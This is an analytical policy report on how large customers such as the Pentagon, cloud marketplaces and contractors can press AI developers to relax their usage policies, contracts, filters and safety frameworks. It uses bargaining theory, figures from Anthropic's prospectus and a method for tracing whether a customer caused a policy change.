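# Large customers' leverage over AI developers' safety and usage policies

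## Where a customer's demands meet an AI developer's rules

Developers of large AI models publish rules on how people may use them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, forbids customers to use it to design weapons or to track people without their consent. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini, also set limits. An individual subscriber must accept these rules or go without the product. A government department or a cloud company can bargain, because losing its business may hurt the developer more than relaxing a rule would. This leverage may allow large customers to change what people can do with a developer's models.

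In early 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) pressed several developers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI and Google signed agreements on different terms. Those differences are easier to understand knowing that a limit on use can be set in four places. A customer who cannot change a limit in one place may be able to avoid it through another.

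### The four places

| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published usage policy | The developer alone | The full text and every edit |
| Negotiated contract | The developer and the customer together | Usually nothing, unless a party or a court releases it |
| Trained behaviour and filters | The developer, and the customer too if the contract gives it a say | The public model's behaviour, but not that of a version on classified networks |
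| Safety framework | The developer, by whatever procedure it has adopted | The full text, and the stated reasons for major changes |

A usage policy is a developer's published list of what customers may and may not do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends input to Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud provider, a reseller or another company's product. Anthropic monitors for breaches and can slow, suspend or end a customer's access. It can also change the policy on its own authority, and promises only to update it as the technology and its risks change.

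A customer can negotiate a contract exception that lets it do what the usage policy otherwise forbids. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic described exceptions in 2024 that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns. The bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious hacking still applied to those agencies. The present usage policy gives Anthropic a standing power to tailor its restrictions for "certain governmental customers" if it judges that the contract and the safeguards adequately address the possible harms. Outsiders rarely see the terms of these exceptions. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen noted that the full scope of OpenAI's safeguards with the Pentagon was uncertain because nobody had released the contract.

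Developers train models to refuse some requests and run separate filters, called classifiers, on inputs and outputs. A customer can also ask for a model that behaves differently. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced models for US national security agencies that "refuse less" when handling classified information, according to *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Anthropic built them using feedback from its government customers and put them through the same safety tests as its other models. Fewer refusals need not mean looser limits on use, since an analyst needs a model that will work with documents marked secret. But a similar request can go further and loosen those limits, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

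It can be hard for outsiders to tell what a customer and a developer have agreed, as a draft contract between the Pentagon and OpenAI shows. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the draft described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". The outlet obtained the document by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it, and a Pentagon spokesman says that no active contract contains the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The denials may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check them because the government has blacked out all the text under the relevant heading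 in the update that OpenAI signed on 27 February.

A customer and a developer can bargain over who controls the safety filters. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

The safety framework is a separate document of a developer's public commitments on testing, safeguards and the conditions for training or releasing a model. It is the hardest of the four to change quietly. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with some powers over the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect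 and log what changed. The log lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes part of this a legal requirement. Developers of the most computationally demanding models with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework, comply with it, and justify any material change within 30 days.

### One request in all four places

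A government agency might buy the location records and browsing histories of millions of its country's citizens and want a model to pick out people to scrutinise further. US agencies, including the Defense Department, already buy such data from brokers and increasingly use AI to analyse it at scale, as Bang and Gallagher reported for Bloomberg. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* cites New York Times reporting that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, pushed Anthropic for permission to collect and process commercial data of this kind.

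Anthropic's published policy rules out the request. Its ban on tracking people without consent covers "analysis of previously collected data", so it applies even though the agency bought the records rather than gathering them. The policy also forbids using Claude to suggest whom to investigate. The agency could still run aggregated or anonymised analysis, such as counting how many phones cross a border each day, but could not use the results to single anyone out.

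A contract could let an agency do something that a developer's published policy bans. If Anthropic had agreed to an exception for the Pentagon, the text of its ban would not have changed, so the policy would not have revealed the exception. Anthropic did not agree, and its dispute with the Pentagon followed. A contract can also override all of a developer's own rules. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that the Pentagon asked to use ChatGPT for "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, which meant that OpenAI could not impose restrictions of its own.

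Even when a contract contains a limit, a few words decide whether it covers the request. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes passages from the company's contract for classified networks. The original text permitted "all lawful purposes" and barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Data that anyone can buy from a broker is arguably not private, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that this wording did not prevent the use of such data. On 2 March, days after the signing, the two sides added a sentence covering "commercially acquired" personal data. This seems to rule out the agency's request, though perhaps not completely. The new text forbids intentional or deliberate surveillance, and Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* raises the question of what happens to Americans whose records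 turn up incidentally in a large dataset. An agency that searches a bulk file for foreign suspects will process many such records.

Even when a contract permits a use, the model may not carry it out. A model trained to avoid compiling dossiers may refuse, or a classifier may stop the output, and the agency would then need a less restrictive version or some control over the settings. A filter can therefore keep a limit in force after the contract has dropped it. OpenAI hosts the models itself and runs its own classifiers, and it argues that this lets it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. It is unclear how much this would help OpenAI in a dispute. OpenAI says it has full discretion over the filters, but the contract passages it published do not include such a term. If a filter blocked a lawful use, the Pentagon could point to "all lawful purposes" and complain that it was not getting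 what it paid for. Google's reported contract leaves less room for argument. It states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but PYMNTS, again citing The Information, reports that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions on use.

The safety framework has almost no bearing on the request. Anthropic's framework covers catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that carry out sabotage, and AI that automates research in sensitive fields. The company refers other concerns to the usage policy. An officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the framework, but a surveillance contract would not conflict with it. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions to the usage policy did depend on the framework, because they applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier below the one that called for stronger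 safeguards. The clause on government contracts in the current usage policy has no such limit.

California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The law requires developers to disclose restrictions on a model's use when they release it, but only "generally applicable" ones. On a plain reading, they need not disclose an exception made for a single agency.

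Military buyers have a serious complaint about suppliers' leverage over them. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state which builds its operations around a private model lets the supplier shape military decisions without any formal authority. The supplier can write refusals into the model, alter its behaviour in an update, or withdraw it, and the operator may be unable to work out why the system suppressed an answer at a critical moment. Wei and Shu propose that the state treat every model as replaceable and run its own layer of rules and approvals on top. The paper is conceptual and includes no empirical tests. Still, a ministry that followed the advice would also bargain better, because it could switch models if talks failed.

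### Three routes to the customer

The rules that apply to a customer depend partly on how the customer buys. In a direct sale, the developer knows the buyer and negotiates every term. OpenAI's classified contract is a direct sale, and OpenAI's security-cleared engineers work alongside the users.

Many customers buy instead through a cloud marketplace, a service on which a cloud company offers other developers' models. Anthropic sold Claude to US intelligence agencies this way in 2024, through Amazon Web Services (AWS). Anthropic's usage policy expressly applies on such platforms, but OpenAI's did not always apply in practice. The Pentagon experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2023, when OpenAI banned military use, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon reportedly used Microsoft workaround to test OpenAI models despite ban*. That account rests on Wired's unnamed sources,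 but Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the government that year and that Microsoft's own terms of service applied. If the reporting is right, the Pentagon did not need to ask OpenAI for an exception because it could buy access from Microsoft.

The remaining route is through a contractor that builds the model into its own product. Palantir, a data analytics company with large defence contracts, is the main example. It joined with Anthropic and AWS in November 2024 to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so a single sale can pass through both a contractor and a cloud company. Palantir is also the main way Claude reaches the UK Ministry of Defence, according to Rosen. Searching for a developer's government business under its own name can miss sales made this way. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*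 (2024) did not find OpenAI among the named contractors on a group of government contracts, but cautioned that partnerships with the primary contractors might obscure its work.

### Who is asking, and in what capacity

Three kinds of large customer want different things from AI developers. Governments ask for uses that the policy forbids to everyone else, and they can point to legal powers and public duties that a private firm lacks. Cloud companies buy access to resell it, so they care about which customers they may serve and whose terms apply. Other businesses put models into their own products and processes, where rules add to their costs. For example, Anthropic's rules require an insurer that uses Claude to decide claims to have a qualified person review each decision before acting on it, unless the decision is simply to pay. The insurer must also tell the claimant that AI played a part.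 A big insurer has an obvious reason to want these requirements relaxed, but the clause on tailored contracts mentions only governments. Anthropic openly offers other customers a vetting process, through which approved users in fields such as cyber security and the life sciences can get adjusted safeguards.

Pressure from a customer works through the sale. The customer threatens to buy less, or nothing, and the developer can refuse if it is willing to bear the loss. Three other pressures can produce the same change in a developer's rules:

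- Regulation binds the developer whether or not the regulator buys anything. SB 53 would apply to Anthropic if California had never paid for a single Claude subscription.
- Investors work through capital and votes. They may want looser rules for the sake of growth, or tighter ones for fear of scandal.
- Competition requires no demand from anyone. When Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, it explained that a developer who paused alone might only let those with the weakest protections set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry.

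One organisation often exerts several of these pressures. The Intercept (2024) reported that by January 2024 Microsoft, a major defence contractor, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was reselling its software. Microsoft could therefore make a request as an investor, as a reseller or as a supplier trying to satisfy its own military customers.

Governments can also be both customers and holders of legal power over a developer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon, while negotiating with Anthropic as a buyer, threatened it with one of two legal measures unless it accepted "all lawful use". One was a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that excludes a company's products from certain government systems and contracts. The other was compulsion under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law that lets the government commandeer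 private production. The paper also reports that federal procurement rules then in development would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. Under those rules, a developer could no longer negotiate that term with each agency and would have to accept it or give up the federal business the rules cover.

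## How to estimate a customer's leverage

An outsider can roughly estimate what a developer would lose by refusing a customer and what it would lose by changing a rule. The customer's bill is only one part of this estimate, and for a fast-growing developer it can be one of the smallest. Between 1950 and 1985, sociologists and economists identified most of the other parts.

### What makes a supplier depend on a customer

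The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. Dependence grows the more a party wants something the other controls, and shrinks the more easily it can get that thing elsewhere. A customer that brings in a tenth of a developer's revenue may therefore have little power if other buyers are waiting for the same computing capacity. Those buyers are the developer's outside option, which is what a party can fall back on if a deal fails.

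*The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, applied this idea to organisations and distinguished the size of an exchange from how badly a party would manage without it. Half of the 500 largest US companies pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but this spending made up less than 0.1% of those companies' total expenses in the third quarter of 2026, as Fried reported in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). They would hardly notice a larger bill, but might struggle if their programmers lost the model they work with.

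Pfeffer and Salancik also wrote that an organisation is more likely to comply with a demand if the party making it can see whether the organisation has complied, and if complying doesn't conflict with what others want. A government can read its own contract, so it knows whether it got the term it asked for. But the developer's staff and other customers may object to that term.

Large buyers can be a useful check on large sellers. In *American Capitalism* (1952), John Kenneth Galbraith called this countervailing power. One of his examples was Sears, which bought tyres in the 1930s for 29 to 40% less than the going price. The Pentagon could similarly say that a few private firms control a technology the state needs, and that the state uses its size to resist their conditions. Galbraith thought that countervailing power stops working when demand exceeds supply, because a seller with a queue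 of buyers doesn't have to make concessions to any of them.

A supplier can also become dependent on a customer after signing a contract. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave an example in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). A publisher agrees to pay the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the best offer from anyone else is $3,500, so the publisher can push the price down by almost $2,000 a day before the owner would do better to switch customers. Economists call this hold-up. Oliver Williamson described the general pattern in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A supplier chooses among many possible customers, invests in serving one, and then has only one buyer for what it built.

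Hold-up depends on how specialised the investment is. A developer can use ordinary computing capacity to serve any customer, but it would have more trouble finding another use for security-cleared staff or a model adapted to classified networks. So a defence contract can expose a developer to more hold-up than a commercial contract of the same value. The agency can also depend on the developer. If it has approved one model for secret work and built software around it, it must repeat much of that effort to switch to another model.

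John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gives a way to predict where two parties will settle. Each party has a fallback, which is the payoff it would get if the talks failed. Nash set out some conditions for a reasonable settlement and showed that the only deal that meets them is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. If they can divide the value in money, each gets its fallback plus half of what remains. Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total, and the developer's fallback is 20 and the customer's is 40. Each gets 20 of the remaining 40, so the developer ends up with 40. If the developer finds another buyer and its fallback rises to 40, it ends up with 50.

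Nash extended the model in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) by letting each side choose what it would do if the talks failed. A threat helps the party making it if carrying it out would hurt the other party more. If carrying out a threat would lower the customer's payoff by 1 and the developer's by 10, the threat moves the settlement by 4.5 in the customer's favour.

The model assumes that both sides know the numbers and can split the value. A ban on autonomous weapons is hard to split, although the parties can bargain over its wording. Neither side can be sure how much the other would sacrifice for a principle.

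### The bargaining test

These ideas can be combined into a test. A developer that weighs costs in money will yield when:

> direct loss + knock-on losses − replacement revenue > cost of the concession

The direct loss is the profit the developer would have earned from the customer. For AI models, this may be only modestly less than the revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put the cost of serving Anthropic's customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. On those figures, Anthropic loses about 85 cents of profit, before selling costs, for each dollar of revenue it loses.

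The estimate should also include the customer's likely future spending, because a developer that loses a customer also loses any growth in that customer's spending. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor research firm Sacra.

Knock-on losses come from how people react to the developer's refusal. Other customers may leave, investors may demand better terms, and the customer it refused may deliberately cause further damage.

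Replacement revenue is easy to overestimate because it includes only sales that the developer could not have made if the customer had stayed. A developer that is short of computing capacity can replace revenue by selling the capacity the customer was using to someone else. If the developer had spare capacity, it could have made those sales anyway, so they don't count.

The downsides of the concession are the hardest part to estimate. Other customers may ask for the same exception, engineers may resign, and the newly permitted use may do harm. A developer that has publicly promised to keep the rule must also count everything it would lose by breaking or withdrawing that promise. Some directors must consider more than money. For example, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

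The buyer has a sum of its own. It will walk away when:

> cost of living with the rule > value of the service lost + cost of switching − value of the substitute

Suppose a bank that pays a developer $20 million a year threatens to leave unless the developer drops a rule. If the bank left, the developer would expect to lose another $10 million from banks that followed and earn $15 million by reselling the capacity, for a net loss of $15 million. If dropping the rule would cost $12 million, the developer should drop it if it believes the threat. But if the rule costs the bank only $8 million a year in staff time, while leaving would cost it $20 million in rebuilt software and worse results, the bank is bluffing. A developer that doesn't know the bank's costs has to guess, and on these numbers it should drop the rule only if it thinks the bank is more than 80% likely to leave.

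The two sums together give four possible outcomes:

| | Buyer would rather accept the rule than leave | Buyer would rather leave than accept the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Developer would rather concede than lose the buyer** | Either may give way, depending on price, deadlines and nerve | The developer changes the rule |
| **Developer would rather lose the buyer than concede** | The rule stands | They part |

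### Evidence from other industries

Studies of other industries suggest that customers can change how suppliers behave, though often by less than their size would imply. Salancik's *Interorganizational Dependence and Responsiveness to Affirmative Action* (1979) examined how 78 US defence contractors responded to pressure to hire more women. Contractors that depended more on government sales tended to be more responsive. An AI developer with a defence contract is in a similar position, although the study's sample is small and old.

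In *Socially Responsible Corporate Customers* (2021), Rui Dai, Hao Liang and Lilian Ng used international supply-chain data to study private customers. They found that when customers behaved more responsibly towards society and the environment, their suppliers later did so too, but they found no such influence from suppliers to customers. Responsible companies might simply choose suppliers that were already improving, so the researchers also compared companies whose shareholders narrowly passed a proposal on social responsibility with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected one, since the two groups should be otherwise similar. This comparison supported the conclusion that customers were influencing their suppliers.

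Conditions inside a factory are harder for a customer to change. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), by Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause, analysed audits of more than 800 of Nike's suppliers in 51 countries. Nike had a code of conduct, inspectors and the power to take its orders elsewhere, but working conditions at nearly 80% of the suppliers stayed the same or got worse.

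One explanation is that customers pay little for compliance. Greg Distelhorst and Locke followed more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries for *Does Compliance Pay?* (2018). When a factory began meeting its buyers' labour and environmental standards, its annual orders rose by about 4% on average (between 1% and 7%, allowing for the margin of error). If compliance costs the owner more than the profit on those extra orders, the owner has no commercial reason to comply.

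A large buyer may win no concessions if it has no other supplier to turn to. *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (Sara Fisher Ellison and Christopher Snyder, 2010) compared the prices that US buyers paid for antibiotics. Large drugstores got a modest discount on drugs from competing manufacturers and no discount on drugs that only one firm made. Hospitals got much bigger discounts because they could restrict which drugs their doctors prescribed, which made the manufacturers compete. The Pentagon's position resembles a hospital's. Its leverage over any one AI developer probably depends more on other developers' willingness to sign a contract than on the size of its budget.

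Dai and colleagues, like Locke and his co-authors, studied customers who wanted stricter conduct, which costs suppliers money and which they can fake. A customer who asks for an "any lawful use" term wants looser conduct, which the developer can grant by changing a sentence that the customer can check. Customers may therefore find it easier to loosen an AI developer's rules than Nike found it to improve its suppliers' factories.

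### Anthropic's customers

The best public evidence on a developer's customers comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Rijo reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. Sacra calculates from an amended November filing that revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.242 billion.

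In 2025 Anthropic depended heavily on two customers, which it did not name. Each provided 12% of its revenue, or about $550 million. Many of its largest customers had no long-term contract and could stop spending, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which draws on Reuters' account of a draft of the prospectus.

By 2026 Anthropic was less dependent on any one customer. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue from January to September, and none exceeded 10%. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) and Sacra both report these figures from the filing. Sacra adds that customers outside the top five provided 79% of third-quarter revenue, leaving 21% for the top five. If the same five companies led throughout the nine months, their share must have been about 29% in the first half. Anthropic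 warns that some customers' shares may rise again.

Anthropic's sales channels are much more concentrated. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft carried 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), though McEachran gives the same share for the nine months to September. The share was 11% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (2026), which cites Reuters' account of the draft.

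The Herfindahl index measures the concentration of customers and channels on one scale. It is the sum of the squares of their percentage shares. A company with a single customer scores 10,000, and one with a hundred equal customers scores 100. Squaring gives extra weight to large shares, which suits an estimate of leverage because one customer with 10% of revenue can make a more serious threat than ten unconnected customers with 1% each.

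Anthropic has not published every share, so most of these scores rest on assumed splits:

| What the index measures | What Anthropic disclosed | Split used (%) | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers, 2025 | Two at 12% each | 12, 12 (disclosed) | 288 |
| Customers, January to September 2026 | Top five about 25%, none above 10% | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 (assumed) | 125 |
| Customers, January to September 2026 | The same | 10, 10, 3, 1, 1 (assumed) | 211 |
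| Marketplaces, first half of 2026 | Three with 48% between them | 16, 16, 16 (assumed) | 768 |
| Marketplaces, first half of 2026 | The same | 30, 12, 6 (assumed) | 1,080 |

The customer scores leave out customers outside the top two or five. If each remaining customer had 1% of revenue, the scores would rise by about 75. The marketplace scores leave out direct sales because no outside company controls that channel. Even so, the lowest marketplace score is more than three times the highest customer score in 2026.

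No customer exceeds 10% of Anthropic's revenue, even though three cloud marketplaces carry 48% of it, because Anthropic treats the business that uses Claude as its customer and the cloud company as a distributor. At least one of the marketplaces must carry 16% or more, so if Anthropic treated the cloud companies as its customers, at least one would almost certainly exceed 10%. Someone who reads only the figure for the largest customer would miss the companies with the most influence over Anthropic's sales.

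If a marketplace dropped Claude, Anthropic would lose only part of the revenue from that marketplace, since many of its customers could buy from Anthropic directly. Anthropic would also keep more of each direct sale. Reuters estimated that the cloud companies took about 16 cents of every marketplace dollar in 2025, or $351 million. But Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the money that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025, so a dispute could delay payments even from customers who wanted to stay.

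Most customers can leave quickly. Kahn reported that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and that its contracts often let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. According to Sacra, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future spending by the end of September. That equals about 75 days of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not anyone uses it. While demand exceeds capacity, it can resell a departing customer's share, so hold-up is a mild risk. If demand fell, the same contracts would give every large customer more leverage. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign for several years with a minimum spend, which would reduce that risk.

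### Two figures that mislead

Some accounts still describe Anthropic as dependent on two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. This dates from August 2025, when VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported that they accounted for about $1.2 billion of a $4 billion milestone in Anthropic's annualised revenue. That would be 30%, but the same article puts annualised revenue at $5 billion and the share at nearly a quarter. The two customers in the prospectus may well be the same companies. Some investors guessed that they were, according to an earlier report by The Information cited in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026).

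Both tools had good alternatives to Anthropic, since each already offered models from several developers, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was a major investor in OpenAI. Their makers might have been able to press Anthropic hard over price or safeguards in 2025. No customer is above 10% in 2026, so the old share can't be used to estimate any customer's current leverage.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* repeats the Cursor and Copilot share as though it were current. It also gives the other misleading figure, a finding by the business payments company Ramp that the top 1% of business customers generate 80% of business revenue at both developers. This doesn't contradict the 25% in Anthropic's prospectus, which is five companies' share of all Anthropic's revenue, including individual subscriptions. Ramp's figure is a share of spending by only the businesses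 in its data.

Anthropic's own figures can look even more lopsided than Ramp's. According to Sacra, its 11,900 largest customers generated 74% of revenue in the year to September 2026, and they were about 0.03% of its roughly 40 million customers. But 11,900 companies can't make a joint threat unless something makes them act together. A government order to stop using a supplier could make a large group of them do so.

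### What the Pentagon's contract was worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount evenly, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year, but actual payments could be lower.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Pentagon's largest possible share, at $100 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April to June 2025, just before the award | $787 million | 3.2% |
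| All of 2025 | $4.585 billion | 2.2% |
| January to March 2026, when Anthropic refused | $4.731 billion | 0.5% |
| January to September 2026 | $33.242 billion | 0.2% |

The contract's full $200 million is 4.4% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every 26 hours. It estimated that it earned far more than $200 million from customers who broke its rules. Anthropic also had other federal business, including sales to other agencies and some sales through Palantir and Amazon. Still, the direct loss was small relative to revenue by the time of the dispute, and became smaller as revenue grew.

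The Pentagon's leverage must therefore have come mainly from the risk that Anthropic would lose other customers. It had threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can push other companies to stop using a supplier. At the revenue rate of early 2026, losing customers who provided 5% of revenue would have cost Anthropic about $950 million a year, more than nine times what the contract could pay. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose marketplaces carried nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, also do business with the Pentagon, so an order barring defence contractors from any dealings with Anthropic would have applied to them too.

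This is the kind of threat Nash described, in which one party can hurt the other more than it hurts itself. It also explains why a government can have leverage that a private customer with a much larger account lacks. If one of Anthropic's five largest customers left, it could not order the other four to follow.

The size of the knock-on losses is hard to estimate. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, according to the amended filing cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That growth shows that Anthropic could survive the losses, but not that they were small, because revenue might have grown faster without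 the dispute. Refusing may also have won Anthropic some customers, and an estimate should include those gains.

If the Pentagon left Anthropic, it would lose Claude and have to replace it in systems that already used it, but OpenAI and Google were willing to supply substitutes, which made leaving easier. The Pentagon also had reason to think that accepting Anthropic's limits would do it harm. If it let one supplier decide which lawful uses to allow, others could ask for the same, and commanders might find that they couldn't rely on a system when they needed it. Neither side conceded, so the case belongs in the bottom right of the table of outcomes. Anthropic seems to have judged that conceding would be worse than the designation, either financially or by the other standards that its directors apply.

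### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed much less and, according to PYMNTS, has not said what share of its revenue any single customer provides. It does report that more than 9,000 organisations have each processed over 10 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) through its developer service, and that nearly 200 have passed a trillion. This suggests a broad base of heavy users. But token counts are a poor guide to revenue, because prices differ between models and large customers may negotiate discounts.

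OpenAI also sells to far more individuals. Sacra reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. Many of them pay nothing, but a large number of subscribers would make any one organisation's account less important. PYMNTS cites a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that put OpenAI's share of business spending on access to models at about 27% in 2025 and Anthropic's at about 40%.

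Outsiders lack the figures needed for the test: the size of OpenAI's largest accounts, how much it earns from governments, how long its contracts run, and how much of its business goes through Microsoft's cloud. Even if OpenAI published its revenue from Microsoft's cloud, a reader could not compare it directly with Anthropic's marketplace revenue. When a customer spends a dollar on Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of such a sale, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions, and Anthropic replies that it follows the accounting rules. Futurum Group considers both methods defensible.

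The choice of method can make a sales channel look less important than it is. If a developer's customers spend $50 million with it directly and $50 million through a cloud company, the cloud channel provides 50% of revenue under Anthropic's method. Under OpenAI's, it provides $10 million out of $60 million, or 17%, although the same customers bought the same service.

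## How to tell whether a customer caused a policy change

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all relaxed rules that had kept their models out of military or intelligence work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreements worth up to $200 million each, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in its later lawsuit against the government. This sequence does not establish that the Pentagon obtained the changes, because a developer can relax a rule for reasons unrelated to a customer, and even a customer with leverage may never use it.

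A customer caused a policy change if, without that customer, the developer would not have made it or would have made it later. The customer may have demanded the change and threatened to leave. Or the developer may have guessed that the customer wouldn't buy under the existing rule, and relaxed it before anyone asked. Both involve leverage, because the developer changes the rule to avoid losing business. A demand usually leaves evidence in letters and draft contracts, but a guess may leave none outside the developer's own files.

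### The tracing procedure

1. Compare the old wording with the new. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many web pages. Note what the developer deleted and added, and whether the change helps every customer or only one kind. Few things other than a buyer's wishes explain an edit that helps only that buyer.
2. Set the change against the dates of the buyer's talks, pilots and awards. Use the date when the developer began applying the new rule, if it is public, because the announcement can come months later.
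3. Read the developer's stated reason, and check whether it has given more than one. A reason that names a buyer's project is more informative than an appeal to clarity, since a company accused of bending its rules for a buyer has little to gain by inventing it.
4. Look for records that the developer did not write for the public, such as contracts, internal messages and sworn testimony. For example, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on records that the outlet sued to get. Check who wrote each document, for what purpose, and whether it is the final version.
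5. Test the rival explanations: competition, a change of government, changed views inside the company, and better technology. Each has consequences that an outsider can check. If a new government prompted the change, the change should not predate that government. If competition did, a rival should usually have moved first.

### Why timing is weak evidence

A large buyer and a developer are in contact so often that almost any policy change will fall near some event in their relationship. Suppose they reach a milestone, such as a pilot or an award, every six months, and an investigator is suspicious of any change within two months before or after one. These periods cover four months in every six, so two-thirds of unrelated changes would look suspicious. If 90% of the changes that a customer did cause also fall in these periods, suspicious timing is only 1.35 times as likely when the customer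 was responsible. An investigator who initially saw a 50% chance that the customer was responsible should raise it to about 57%.

A written demand for the same change, dated before the developer made it, is much stronger evidence. Suppose investigators find such a demand in 40% of cases where the customer caused the change and in 2% of cases where it didn't. An investigator who initially thought it 50% likely that the customer was responsible should raise that estimate to about 95% after finding one, but lower it only to about 38% after finding none, because most such demands stay secret. These percentages are invented, but finding a demand will shift the estimate more than finding none whenever such demands are rarely found and turn up mostly in cases where the customer was responsible.

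The order of events alone doesn't show whether a customer caused a policy change. When a developer relaxes a rule and wins a contract months later, the buyer may have made the change a condition of the deal. Or the developer may have relaxed the rule to attract the buyer, or for its own reasons, and become eligible for the contract as a result. Internal evidence can distinguish between these explanations, such as a record that the developer intended to keep the rule before the buyer objected, or new wording that the buyer drafted.

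### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI rewrote its usage policy on 10 January 2024. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) compared the two versions. The old one banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new one banned using the service to "harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. It still excluded arms designers but no longer clearly excluded other military users, such as an army's procurement office. When the outlet asked whether the new ban covered all military use, OpenAI's spokesman declined to say.

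OpenAI did not announce the edit. It first said it wanted a clearer page, with principles ordinary users could remember. That may explain the rewrite as a whole, which changed much else, but it is a poor explanation for deleting "military and warfare", which was already clear.

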